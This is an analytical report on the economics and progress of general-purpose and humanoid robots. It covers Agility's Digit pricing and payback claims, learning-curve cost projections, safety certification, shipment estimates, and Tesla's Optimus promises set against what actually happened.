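A general robot makes economic sense when no single task keeps a specialised machine busy. Suppose specialised machines cost $40,000 a year each, while a general robot costs $60,000 and works at half their speed. A large warehouse with one task that lasts all day would do better with the specialised machine, which does twice as much for two-thirds of the price. A small workshop might have five tasks that would each take a specialised machine two hours a day. Five specialised machines would cost $200,000 a year and stand idle most of the time. One general robot could do all five tasks in 20 hours a day for $60,000 a year.

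The same applies to short production runs. As the earlier example of custom car doors showed, a small batch doesn't bring in enough money to cover the cost of programming a conventional robot. Nine hours of demonstrations would cost far less than months of engineering. But robots trained on so little data currently tend to succeed about half the time, so the workshop would lose its savings on setup to failures. General robots will become useful to small firms when a short period of training is enough to make them reliable.

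Even then, it is uncertain how much factories would gain. Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturers have already split their work into tasks for specialised machines and tasks that need human judgement, leaving few jobs where dexterity is the bottleneck. The opposing view is that cheaper, more flexible robots would let smaller firms automate even if they could never justify a custom production line. The second view seems more plausible for national productivity, because a robot that only improved on existing machines would affect just the few industries that already use them.

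### One breakthrough or many engineered parts?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was "just around the corner", and a year later that it was "nearly here". ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, but OODA Loop's *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* predicts that anything similar in robotics will take much longer. Software can spread that fast because people already own the computers they need, whereas somebody has to build and install every robot.

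The technical dispute is whether a sufficiently large and well-trained model would solve most of the remaining problems, or whether engineers will have to solve them separately.

In WGBH's *Researchers are rushing to build AI-powered robots. But will they work?* (2025), Chelsea Finn, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects that developing generalist systems will be more successful than building a system that does one thing very well. The results of Holson's challenges support her view. Holson had thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at least occasionally without them, using only cameras and more demonstrations.

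The rapid improvement of language models is further evidence for scaling. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used an inexpensive robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five tries. By November 2026, language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems by Playground, a company that evaluates them, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 percent over the whole previous year.

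These systems are still far from practical on hard tasks. On the most difficult tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. The leading models do much better on robot tasks than their coding ability would predict, and Playground suggests this is because AI companies have been training their newest models specifically for robots. If so, the recent jump came partly from deliberate work on robotics, not just from general intelligence.

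Those who expect a long engineering effort can point to how much a robot's performance depends on the rest of the system. Berman and colleagues found in July 2026 that language models completed at most 5.5 percent of simulated kitchen tasks when they directed a robot arm themselves. They did far better when supervising a vision-language-action model, but the pair usually did worse than that model alone.

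新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar result from an October 2026 contest in simulation. Four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at physical work such as opening doors and pouring. The organisers also removed parts of the control system one at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success in following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average attempt took 58 minutes instead of 33. Without a record of earlier actions, the robot solved only two of four block puzzles instead of all four, because it kept repeating the same failed movement.

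Other obstacles lie outside the model. Holson says touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far less developed than cameras. A humanoid that loses power falls over, which is dangerous near people, so Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base. The best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery. A better model could make up for some poor sensors, but not for limited battery capacity.

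Advocates of scaling reply that today's limits are temporary. In *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay proposing that language models use robots as tools, the MIT researcher accepts that these models are slow and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but suspects that both problems can be overcome. Faster models would also make some of the current engineering unnecessary and remove part of the reason for using two models.

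The range of things robots can do has grown faster than experienced roboticists expected, which supports the scaling side. The evidence for that side is much weaker on reliability, and commercial use requires failures to become rare. Playground projects that the best language model will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year if progress continues at the pace seen since September 2026. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter.

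These projections give a rough idea of how long higher reliability might take. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81, while going to one in four multiplies them by three. The robots at Mercedes-Benz had 24 successes for every failure. At 99.9 percent reliability they would have 999, about 42 times as many. Reaching that level would take ten months at the fast pace and almost three and a half years at the slow one.

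Even the slower estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that rare failures are as easy to remove as common ones. When a robot drops every tenth bracket, its developers have plenty of examples to learn from. If it fails only once in 1,000 picks, each time for a different reason, they may need months of operation to collect enough examples of any one fault. Self-driving cars had this problem. Waymo was testing on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024.

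## What an hour of robot work costs

Whether a robot that rents for $8,500 a month is cheaper than a warehouse worker depends mostly on how many hours it runs and how much it gets done in each of them. The useful figure is what a business pays for as much output as one person produces in an hour:

cost per worker-hour of output = (monthly fee or capital charge + integration + supervision + repair) ÷ (hours run per month × throughput ratio)

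A capital charge is the monthly cost of owning a machine, including interest. Integration means fitting the robot into a particular workplace. Firms mostly pay for it once, so the formula spreads the cost over the months the robot is in use. The result can then be compared with the loaded cost of a worker, which is the wage plus payroll taxes, benefits and any agency fee.

### Agility's prices

The most detailed public prices are for Digit, a humanoid that carries bins in warehouses and factories. Its maker, Agility Robotics of Oregon, disclosed them in September 2026 in an S-4, a form that companies file with the US securities regulator before certain mergers. Customers can buy the next model, the Digit v5, or rent it for a periodic fee under a robots-as-a-service contract (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

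| | Rental | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $8,500 a month | $200,000 |
| Deployment | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Software and maintenance | Included | $36,000 a year |
| Total over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |

Agility warns that actual contracts may differ from these illustrative prices.

A robot that works one 40-hour shift a week runs for 173 hours a month, so the rental fee comes to $49 an hour. Spreading the deployment fee over five years adds $417 a month and raises the cost to $51 an hour. The next table includes the deployment fee and shows the cost per worker-hour of output at different throughput ratios.

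| Schedule | Hours a month | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift, 5 days a week | 173 | $51 | $73 | $103 |
| Two 8-hour shifts, 5 days a week | 347 | $26 | $37 | $51 |
| Two 10-hour shifts, 6 days a week | 520 | $17 | $25 | $34 |

*Agility Robotics*, by the investor Sankar (2026), puts the loaded cost of American warehouse labour at $24 to $28 an hour, based on a median wage of $18.38. Excluding the deployment fee, the robot Digit matches that cost if it runs about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts. If Digit does only 70 percent as much work per hour as a person, the work a person does in an hour would cost $37 with Digit running 330 hours a month, and it would have to run about 470 hours a month to match the cost of labour.

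Agility compares Digit with a more expensive worker, who costs $30.50 an hour. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that the robot then breaks even at about 68 hours a week. At $26 an hour, the middle of Sankar's range, it breaks even at 79 hours a week.

The throughput ratio is the biggest unknown. Agility hasn't published how many bins Digit moves in an hour, as Rojas points out, and it sets targets separately in each contract. Rojas also reports that about two humanoids are currently needed to match one worker. If so, the last column of the table is the relevant one.

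The table also leaves out supervision. An attendant who costs $26 an hour and looks after 12 robots adds about $2 to the cost of each robot-hour. At the 95 percent success rate in the earlier example, an attendant can manage only two robots, which raises the added cost to $13.

The $17 figure also requires quick charging, because it is based on a robot working 120 hours in a six-day week. According to The Robot Report, an earlier Digit spent one hour charging for every two it worked, which limits a robot to 96 hours. The new model recharges in nine minutes, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*, so battery life may no longer prevent a 120-hour week.

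### A claimed payback of 1.1 years

Agility told investors that a customer who buys a Digit could recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years. *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reconstructs the calculation. A robot that runs 120 hours a week and replaces $30.50 of labour an hour does $190,000 worth of work a year, close to its $200,000 price.

That leaves out the deployment fee and the yearly charge for software and maintenance. With both included, payback takes 1.4 years, which most businesses would still consider very quick. But if the robot works only one shift of 40 hours a week, it saves $27,000 a year after upkeep, and payback takes eight years, three more than Agility expects the robot to last.

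Payback also takes longer if the robot is slower than a person and labour is cheaper than Agility assumes. If the robot does 70% as much work per hour as a person and labour costs $26 an hour, payback takes 2.8 years even when the robot runs 120 hours a week.

Nobody outside these companies can check which case is realistic. Huxiu found no project for which a company had published the price, the hours worked, the number of human interventions and the money saved. In its planning, Agility assumes each Digit robot will work 31,000 hours over five years, but none has worked that long.

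### Interest rates and the life of the robot

Suppose a customer buys a Digit with a five-year loan that also covers the deployment fee. At 5 percent interest, the loan, software and maintenance together cost about $7,150 a month, or $21 an hour on two eight-hour shifts. At 12 percent, they cost $7,900 a month, or $23 an hour. The interest rate affects the hourly cost much less than adding a second shift, which halves it.

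The robot's lifespan has a larger effect. If the robot lasts three years instead of five, the cost at 12 percent interest rises to almost $30 an hour. Sankar notes that in 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is robots at customers' sites. The filing doesn't include a reason, but Sankar suspects that older robots went out of use before their assumed five years were up.

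Customers who rent bear that risk only until their contract ends, and Agility bears it after that, which partly explains why renting costs more. Agility also has to pay for each robot before it collects the fees. Materials for 1,000 robots would cost $150 million at launch. In Sankar's example, Agility borrows 80 percent of that at 12 percent over three years. Repayments take $3,986 of each robot's $8,500 monthly fee, and servicing takes another $1,250.

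### How far could Agility cut its price?

Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Ars Technica that the company's robot rental fee is "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", as quoted in Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026).

At this price, a Digit running two eight-hour shifts a day would save a customer only about 1 percent compared with a $26-an-hour worker, even if it worked at human speed and needed no supervision. The earlier estimate of 10 million robots assumed a saving of 30 percent. To save that much at Agility's current price, a customer would need to run the robot for 490 hours a month, or almost 19 hours a day, six days a week.

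Agility has room to lower its price. By Sankar's reading of the filing, each robot at launch costs $150,000 for materials, $15,000 for delivery and installation, and $15,000 a year for servicing. That comes to $240,000 over five years, compared with $535,000 in rental income. Customers will pay about $100,000 a year, which after servicing costs repays the new model's materials in 21 months. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, sees a mismatch between that fee and the $125,000 worth of materials in the robot's predecessor, but Agility pays for the materials once and collects the fee every year.

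The remaining $295,000 per robot, or $59,000 a year, has to cover research, management and sales. Agility spent $111 million on operations in 2025, so it would need to rent out about 1,900 robots to break even. Its revenue that year was $1.8 million. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362, with no robot sales.

Agility used $86.2 million of cash in its operations in the same six months, according to Simplify's *Agility Robotics*, and warned that it might not be able to stay in business. In November it went public by merging with a listed shell company, which brought in about $465 million. Roughly $620 million had been expected in June, according to Turoczy's *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026* (2026). Holders of about 61.5 percent of the shell company's main class of shares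 had chosen to take their money back, according to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026).

If Agility's costs fall while its fee stays near the cost of labour, the benefit goes to its shareholders first, though the country still gains from the resources saved. But customers who save only 1 percent have little reason to switch, so the fleet would grow slowly. Competition would have to push prices down before robots spread widely.

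### Testing the planned fall in costs

Agility expects its material cost per robot to fall from $150,000 to $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year, and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Many manufactured products have followed a similar pattern, called a learning curve, in which each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by roughly the same percentage. Costs fall because suppliers and workers find better methods, and because larger orders justify cheaper processes, such as casting parts instead of machining them.

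cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Going from 1,000 robots a year to 10,000 takes 3.3 doublings, so a fall from $75,000 to $30,000 implies a learning rate of 24 percent. If Agility starts at 100 robots a year, the first halving implies 19 percent. Learning curves use cumulative output, while Agility's targets are for yearly output, but the two grow at about the same rate while production expands steadily.

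Lithium-ion batteries show that such rates are possible. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, estimated that the price of cells fell by about 20 percent each time the market's cumulative size doubled. At that rate, Digit's material cost would fall from $150,000 at 100 robots a year to $34,000 at 10,000, close to the target. At a learning rate of 10 percent, it would fall only to about $75,000.

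Industrial robots are a less encouraging comparison. Their average price took 15 years to halve after 1990, although each robot also became more capable. Agility needs material costs to fall by 80 percent. Humanoid designs are also still changing, which can undo some of the learning. Materials for the fifth-generation Digit will cost $25,000 more at launch than those for the fourth.

The lowest cost also requires more production than Agility's forecast seems to imply. Agility projects about 800 Digit v5 robots in operation in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If each robot lasts five years, a fleet of 25,000 requires an average of only 5,000 new robots a year. Agility might therefore not reach the $30,000 cost until the mid-2030s or later, even if demand meets its highest projection.

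The consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) is much more optimistic. It projects that an advanced humanoid will sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and cost about $2 an hour to operate. Its optimistic case works out to about 15 million advanced humanoids a year (its market totals divided by its component costs). Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025.

Upkeep makes $2 an hour hard to reach. Agility's $15,000 a year for servicing comes to $2.40 an hour at 120 hours a week, excluding the price of the robot. Roland Berger itself reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use, and that critical parts such as actuators, which move a robot's joints, need to become 50 to 90 percent cheaper. Rojas cites a higher estimate by JPMorgan of $10 to $12 an hour.

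### Why a cheap Chinese humanoid is not yet cheap labour

Chinese humanoids already cost far less than Digit. The Rundown Robotics reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts a market of 50,000 robots and $2 billion in 2026, which implies an average price of about $40,000. Unitree's G1 sells for $13,500.

Part of the difference is in the machines. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, and Roland Berger considers humanoids of that size suitable for simple tasks. Many of the robots sold so far are used for entertainment, so their buyers don't need them to move a guaranteed number of bins per hour.

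The purchase price also excludes most of what a robot needs to be useful at work. Suppose a $40,000 robot needs the same software and maintenance as a Digit, at $3,000 a month, and works half as fast as a person. Over five years of two-shift operation, it would cost $21 to do the work a person does in an hour, before interest, installation and supervision. Even if the robot were free, that work would cost $17.

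American firms may not be able to buy these robots anyway. Black reports that the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its list of banned imports. Chinese makers shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. The ban protects companies such as Agility from their cheapest competitors, but removes pressure to lower their prices.

American robot makers face restrictions on parts, too. Roland Berger counts 13 critical components for which US rules could exclude Chinese suppliers, and expects trade controls to make critical components two to three times as expensive. If such components make up half of a robot's material cost, the total material cost would rise by 50 to 100 percent. That could cancel the savings from two or three doublings of cumulative production, assuming robot costs fall with each doubling at the same rate as battery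 costs.

### Integration

A robot that works well in a laboratory can be much slower when it first arrives at a customer's site. Huxiu describes six parcel-sorting robots from the Chinese company 星动纪元 (Robotera) at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. They handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but only about 100 when they started at the centre. The light was poor, soft bags were mixed with boxes, and the robots kept disconnecting or stopping.

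Engineers spent about half a year on site, adjusting the equipment and training the model by day and watching the robots at night. Output reached about 900 parcels an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May, as fast as the centre's best human sorters. The throughput ratio, measured against an average worker who sorts just over 1,000 parcels an hour, rose from about 0.1 to almost 1.2. The robot time for each parcel cost about 12 times as much at the starting speed as it did at the end, excluding the cost of the engineers.

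The cost of such work per robot depends on how often engineers have to repeat it. Suppose three engineers who each cost $150,000 a year spend six months at a site with six robots. That comes to $37,500 per robot, almost the average price of a Chinese humanoid. If the same work then lets 100 robots at other sites start at full speed, it costs $2,250 per robot. Transfer therefore lets a robot maker spread its engineering costs over many customers.

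Agility's deployment fee of $25,000 is less than 5 percent of the five-year rental price. By contrast, the earlier estimate for Germany was based on the assumption that a complete system with a conventional arm costs three times as much as the arm alone. Makers of humanoids promise low integration costs because the robots can use existing shelves and aisles. But a warehouse may also have to connect the robot to its stock-control software, retrain staff and keep people available for the bins the robot can't handle, and Agility's fee may not cover all of this.

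### Why a balancing robot is hard to certify

Factories traditionally make industrial robots safe by fencing them off and cutting their power when someone opens the gate. This works for a fixed arm with brakes, which stops in place, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power and could land on someone nearby.

A humanoid therefore needs another way to become safe. According to Black, the new Digit puts down its load and squats when it meets a safety situation it doesn't understand. That takes working motors, sensors, software and battery power. To certify the robot for work near people, its maker has to show that the robot can still squat after any plausible single failure, such as a broken sensor or a jammed joint, and that mistakes by the learned model can't override the safety system.

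The longer a robot takes to squat, the more space it needs around it. Suppose squatting takes two seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. The person covers 3.2 metres before the robot is down, and a robot 1.75 metres tall could hit anything within that distance if it fell. It would have to start squatting when the person was still about five metres away, which is a lot of space in a busy warehouse.

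Safety stops also raise the hourly cost. If people come close enough to stop the robot for a fifth of each shift, its throughput ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the hourly cost on two shifts rises from $26 to $32.

Existing safety standards don't solve the problem. The main one for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was substantially revised in 2025, but it assumes machines that stay upright without power. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Roland Berger expects it to take at least two to three years for the standard to be ratified, industry to adopt it and certification services to be set up.

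Agility plans to supply the first Digit v5 robots to selected customers in the first half of 2027, probably before that standard is ready. According to GeekWire, Agility says the model will be the first humanoid safe enough to work alongside people without barriers. Without an agreed standard, each customer, insurer and regulator has to judge the evidence for itself, which adds time and cost at every site. A robot with arms on a stable wheeled base avoids much of this difficulty and can do many of the same jobs on flat floors.

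### Where robots pay first

At Agility's rental price, local wages determine how long a robot has to run to break even. The table assumes the robot works at human speed and needs no supervision.

| Loaded cost of a worker | Hours a month to break even | Equivalent schedule |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 594 | 20 hours a day, every day |
| $26 | 343 | Two 8-hour shifts, 5 days a week |
| $45 | 198 | One 9-hour shift, 5 days a week |

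If the robot can run for at most 20 hours a day, it can't compete with workers who cost less than about $14.70 an hour, a group that includes many of the world's factory workers. The best early customers are sites with high wages and steady work around the clock, such as car plants and large distribution centres in rich countries.

Seasonal businesses are much less promising. A warehouse that runs two shifts for four months of the year and one for the other eight would pay an average of $39 an hour for a Digit. It can hire temporary workers for just the busy months, but with a three-year rental it would keep paying for the robot through the quiet ones. Sankar considers this a risk for Agility too, because a customer who used the robot for only one shift a day probably won't renew.

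Whether automation is profitable depends as much on the size of the task as on wages. Acemoglu's assumption that AI would be profitable in only 23 percent of exposed tasks comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined which visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, American firms could profitably automate with computer vision. It measured the result as a share of the wages firms paid for those tasks. Most firms had too little of any one task to justify the cost of a system. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would cost.

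The 23 percent is probably too low for software now, because general-purpose models can do many visual tasks without custom training. Robots are harder for firms to share than software, because a robot can only be in one place at a time. A Digit that only checked the bakery's ingredients would work 52 hours a month and cost $171 an hour. The bakery would need another 290 hours of useful work for the robot each month to bring its cost down to a worker's $26 an hour.

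## Robots announced, robots shipped and robots at work

The hourly costs in the previous section matter to a country only if robots work those hours. Robot makers shipped roughly 19,000 to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but probably only about 4,000 of them went to factories and warehouses. Digit has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid, but by September 2026 all Digit robots combined had run for about as many hours as 31 full-time employees work in a year. Mobile robots that carry goods are far more common, with about 117,000 sold in 2025.

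### Five counts that are easy to confuse

News about robots tends to mix five different quantities:

- Targets are the numbers a company says it will build or deploy by some date.
- Orders are customers' commitments to buy or rent. They may cover several years, and customers can sometimes cancel them.
- Shipments are robots that have left the maker, whatever the buyer then does with them.
- Installed robots are set up at a customer's site, though they may be on trial or switched off.
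- Hours of paid work are hours in which robots do tasks that the customer would otherwise pay people to do.

Only hours of paid work save labour, and companies rarely publish them. For Digit, there are figures for most of the five.

| Count | Agility's Digit |
|---|---|
| Target | 800 robots in 2027, 7,000 in 2030, up to 25,000 in 2035 |
| Orders | 1,000 robots for one customer, worth more than $300 million |
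| Shipments | Not published |
| Installed | About 75 (an outside estimate) |
| Hours | More than 65,000 operating hours at nine sites |

The order is a single three-year rental contract, according to the venture capital firm Dynamo. At $8,500 a month each, 1,000 robots would bring in $306 million over three years, which fits the published total. The customer also gets warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price) in proportion to the size of its order. If those warrants were worth $60 million, the customer would in effect get a discount of about 20 percent. The warrants make the order weaker evidence of demand at full price. None of these robots is due before 2027.

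The estimate of 75 installed robots comes from the *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) by New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports. The tracker gives a plausible range of 40 to 150 and lists only two sites as publicly verified, heavily used operations.

Agility's Digit robots have run for a combined 65,000 hours, according to Crowe's report on the company's filing. That is about as long as Agility expects two of them to last. If Digit works at human speed, the total equals about 31 years of full-time work by one person, at 2,080 hours a year. If it takes two robots to match one person, it equals about 16 years. The hours may also have included waiting or testing, which would lower these estimates.

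### Three estimates of humanoid shipments

Most figures for humanoid shipments come from market research firms. The table compares estimates for the first half of 2026 from IDC, Smart Analytics Global (SAG) and Counterpoint Research (2026). *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's figures, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports SAG's.

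| | IDC | Counterpoint | SAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Close to 25,000 | Over 22,000 | About 19,100 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 432% | Nearly 300% | 272% |
| Share at work, as each firm defines it | About 30% in real-world work | 13% in manufacturing, 5% in warehousing and logistics, 19% in service and guidance | Over 70% industrial and commercial |
| Number of robots that implies | 7,500 | 4,000 in factories and warehouses, 4,200 in services | 13,400 |

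Counterpoint's and SAG's totals differ by only about 2,900 robots, and the two largest makers account for 2,400 of those. Counterpoint credits the Shanghai company AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with 7,000, while SAG credits them with 8,400 and 5,900. Makers' own announcements can also conflict with analysts' figures. For 2025, IDC ranked AgiBot first with about 5,200 humanoids and Unitree second, but CGTN (2026) reports that Unitree announced more than 5,500.

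Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because some include small models. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, while IDC's total of about 18,500 includes small ones. Only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots that year were full-size. Some firms also leave out robots that never reach an outside customer. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, for example, exclude prototypes, trials before an order and machines for the maker's own use.

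The disagreement over how many robots are at work is much larger, and differing definitions of "commercial" could explain most of it. Commercial customers can include firms that rent out dancing robots for events and shops with robots that greet visitors. Counterpoint notes that AgiBot's X2 is popular in China's entertainment rental market. SAG's figures also suggest a broad definition. Unitree made 31 percent of the robots in SAG's count, so all the other companies' robots together make up only 69 percent. SAG's industrial and commercial share is higher than that, so it must include some of Unitree's robots, many of which go to research, education and performances.

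If service robots count as working, Counterpoint's share is 37 percent, which is close to IDC's figure. For factories and warehouses alone, Counterpoint's 18 percent is the best available guide.

In an interview quoted by the World Internet Conference (2026), Liu Yang, a co-founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Infiforce, said that many "so-called commercial orders" in 2025 were purchases for display or partnerships to collect data. Jiang Han, an analyst at the consultancy Pangoal, said in the same article that customers had not yet started buying on a large scale to raise productivity.

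Still, the number of robots at work is growing quickly. IDC estimates that about 16 percent of the robots shipped in 2025, or 3,000, went to real-world work. The 7,500 in the first half of 2026 are five times the 2025 rate.

### What the best-documented deployments have done

| Robot and site | Task | Duration | Published volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at GXO, Georgia | Moving totes (plastic bins) | Since June 2024 | Over 100,000 totes |
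| Digit at Schaeffler, South Carolina | Moving totes | Daily 8-hour shifts since early 2025 | About 25,000 totes across Schaeffler's sites |
| Digit at Toyota, Canada | Repetitive handling | Not published | Not published |
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | 11 months | Over 90,000 parts |
| AgiBot G2 at Longcheer, Nanchang | Loading and unloading on a tablet line | June 23 to 28, 2026, around the clock | Not published |

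Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* presents the GXO total as proof that Digit can keep up its performance over thousands of cycles. The total is an achievement for a walking robot, but it isn't much work. A person working full time and moving one tote a minute would finish 100,000 in less than ten months. At Schaeffler, a maker of car parts, Digit worked with roughly 98 percent operational accuracy. If that means 2 percent of the totes went wrong, people had to deal with about 500 of them.

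The published tote count also looks low for the hours worked. The counts from GXO and Schaeffler add up to 125,000 totes, and Digit has run for 65,000 hours. The hours cover more sites, more tasks and a longer period, so dividing totes by hours would not give a fair rate. But even a million totes, eight times the published number, would be only about 15 an hour. Either most of the work went uncounted or the robots spent a lot of time waiting.

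Sellers reports that companies also pay Agility about $500,000 to test Digit in their own operations. That would cover more than nine years of a warehouse worker's labour at $26 an hour. Agility's total revenue in 2025 was less than the sum of four such fees.

The BMW trial was on a similar scale. The robots loaded 90,000 parts over 11 months, or about 390 per working day. A person loading one part every 30 seconds would finish that many in a little over three hours. The robots helped build more than 30,000 cars, loading only about three parts for each. Figure then retired them, and BMW is now testing a humanoid from another company, Hexagon Robotics, in Leipzig. BMW describes humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation.

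Eight robots working non-stop for six days at Longcheer would have logged about 1,150 hours, roughly half a worker-year. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls the run a "prototype validation" and reports that the robots told good products from defective ones with 100 percent success, but does not give the number of products. The first workstation took about four months to go live, and AgiBot says later ones took one to two weeks. Copying a workstation within one plant is easier than setting one up in another, because the products and lighting stay the same. If AgiBot can repeat the shorter setup times at other factories, integration will cost much less per robot.

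UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The company wants to reach 80 percent of human efficiency by 2027. Airbus has agreed to buy some Walkers but calls the project early concept testing. The chip maker Texas Instruments has bought some too, though its purchase may partly reflect the fact that it sells components to UBTech.

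### Promises and outcomes

Tesla has made the most prominent promises about humanoids. The table compares the promises of its chief executive, Elon Musk, with what happened to its robot, Optimus.

| Date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 or so robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | None in material use by January 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things by the end of the year | Somewhere between a few hundred and 1,000 built |
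| Before 2026 | High production in 2026, with robots for other companies | Early production in the third quarter of 2026, no outside deliveries |
| April 2026 | Production to start in late July or August | Started by the end of September, output not published |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) collects the first two promises and quotes Musk's statement in January 2026 that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". For 2025 production, Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) cites a report that Tesla had built a few hundred robots after almost eight months, while supply-chain sources told Fast Company Middle East that it had built close to 1,000 before it stopped production. Fortune (2026) reports the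 hope of high production in 2026, but by April Musk was calling the year's production rate "literally impossible to predict" (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026).

On the earnings call of October 21, 2026, Musk said Tesla had installed most of a line in Fremont, California, designed to build a million Optimus robots a year, but would need at least a year to reach that rate. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, the custom gears aren't reliable enough, and the AI needs more work. Tesla left Optimus's capacity blank in its results table and did not disclose orders or revenue for the robot, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). In December, Musk said large-scale production could also come in late 2027, according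 to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and generate training data, because it has no fleet in use to learn from. That is about as many humanoids as all manufacturers shipped in 2025. Tesla's training robots would do no paid work, so its next production figures may be a poor guide to how many of its robots are at work.

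Tesla's record doesn't prove that Optimus will fail, since the company also missed its early production targets for the Model 3 and went on to sell millions of cars. It now has a working production line and says in its quarterly report that its manufacturing process is suitable for a commercial product (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). But Musk's dates for Optimus have been at least two years too early.

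AgiBot's problem is different, because it can clearly build robots. It went from 5,000 to 15,000 humanoids in six months and expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026. It shipped 8,400 to 9,700 in the first half, so it would need to ship at least 30,000 more in the second. Counterpoint forecasts just over 50,000 from all makers in 2026, which leaves about 28,000 for the entire industry in the second half. Zhan Kun, AgiBot's head of supply chain, says the main bottleneck to adoption is finding enough commercially viable uses, not manufacturing capacity.

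UBTech raised its 2026 forecast for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000, but it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. Agility faces its first real test in 2027, when it would have to go from about 75 robots to 800.

### Forecasts, and who has money at stake

The research firm Gartner published the best-known sceptical forecast in January 2026. It predicted that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond experiments, and fewer than 20 would put them into production in manufacturing or supply chains. Gartner expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

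Other forecasters count robots instead of companies, and expect very fast growth:

| Forecaster | Humanoids shipped per year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 | 2030 |
| SAG | 500,000 | 2030 |
| IDC, in April 2026 | 510,000 | 2030 |
| IDC, later in 2026 | Over 750,000 | 2030 |
| Omdia | 2.6 million | 2035 |

The Morgan Stanley figure comes from an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC's earlier figure comes from its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and Omdia's comes from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

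Gartner and the optimists could both be right. If 20 companies each used 1,000 humanoids in 2028, Gartner's forecast would be roughly correct, even if sales to laboratories, schools and shops kept growing. Those 20,000 robots would be less than 1 percent of the at least 3 million that the United States would need to pass the productivity threshold.

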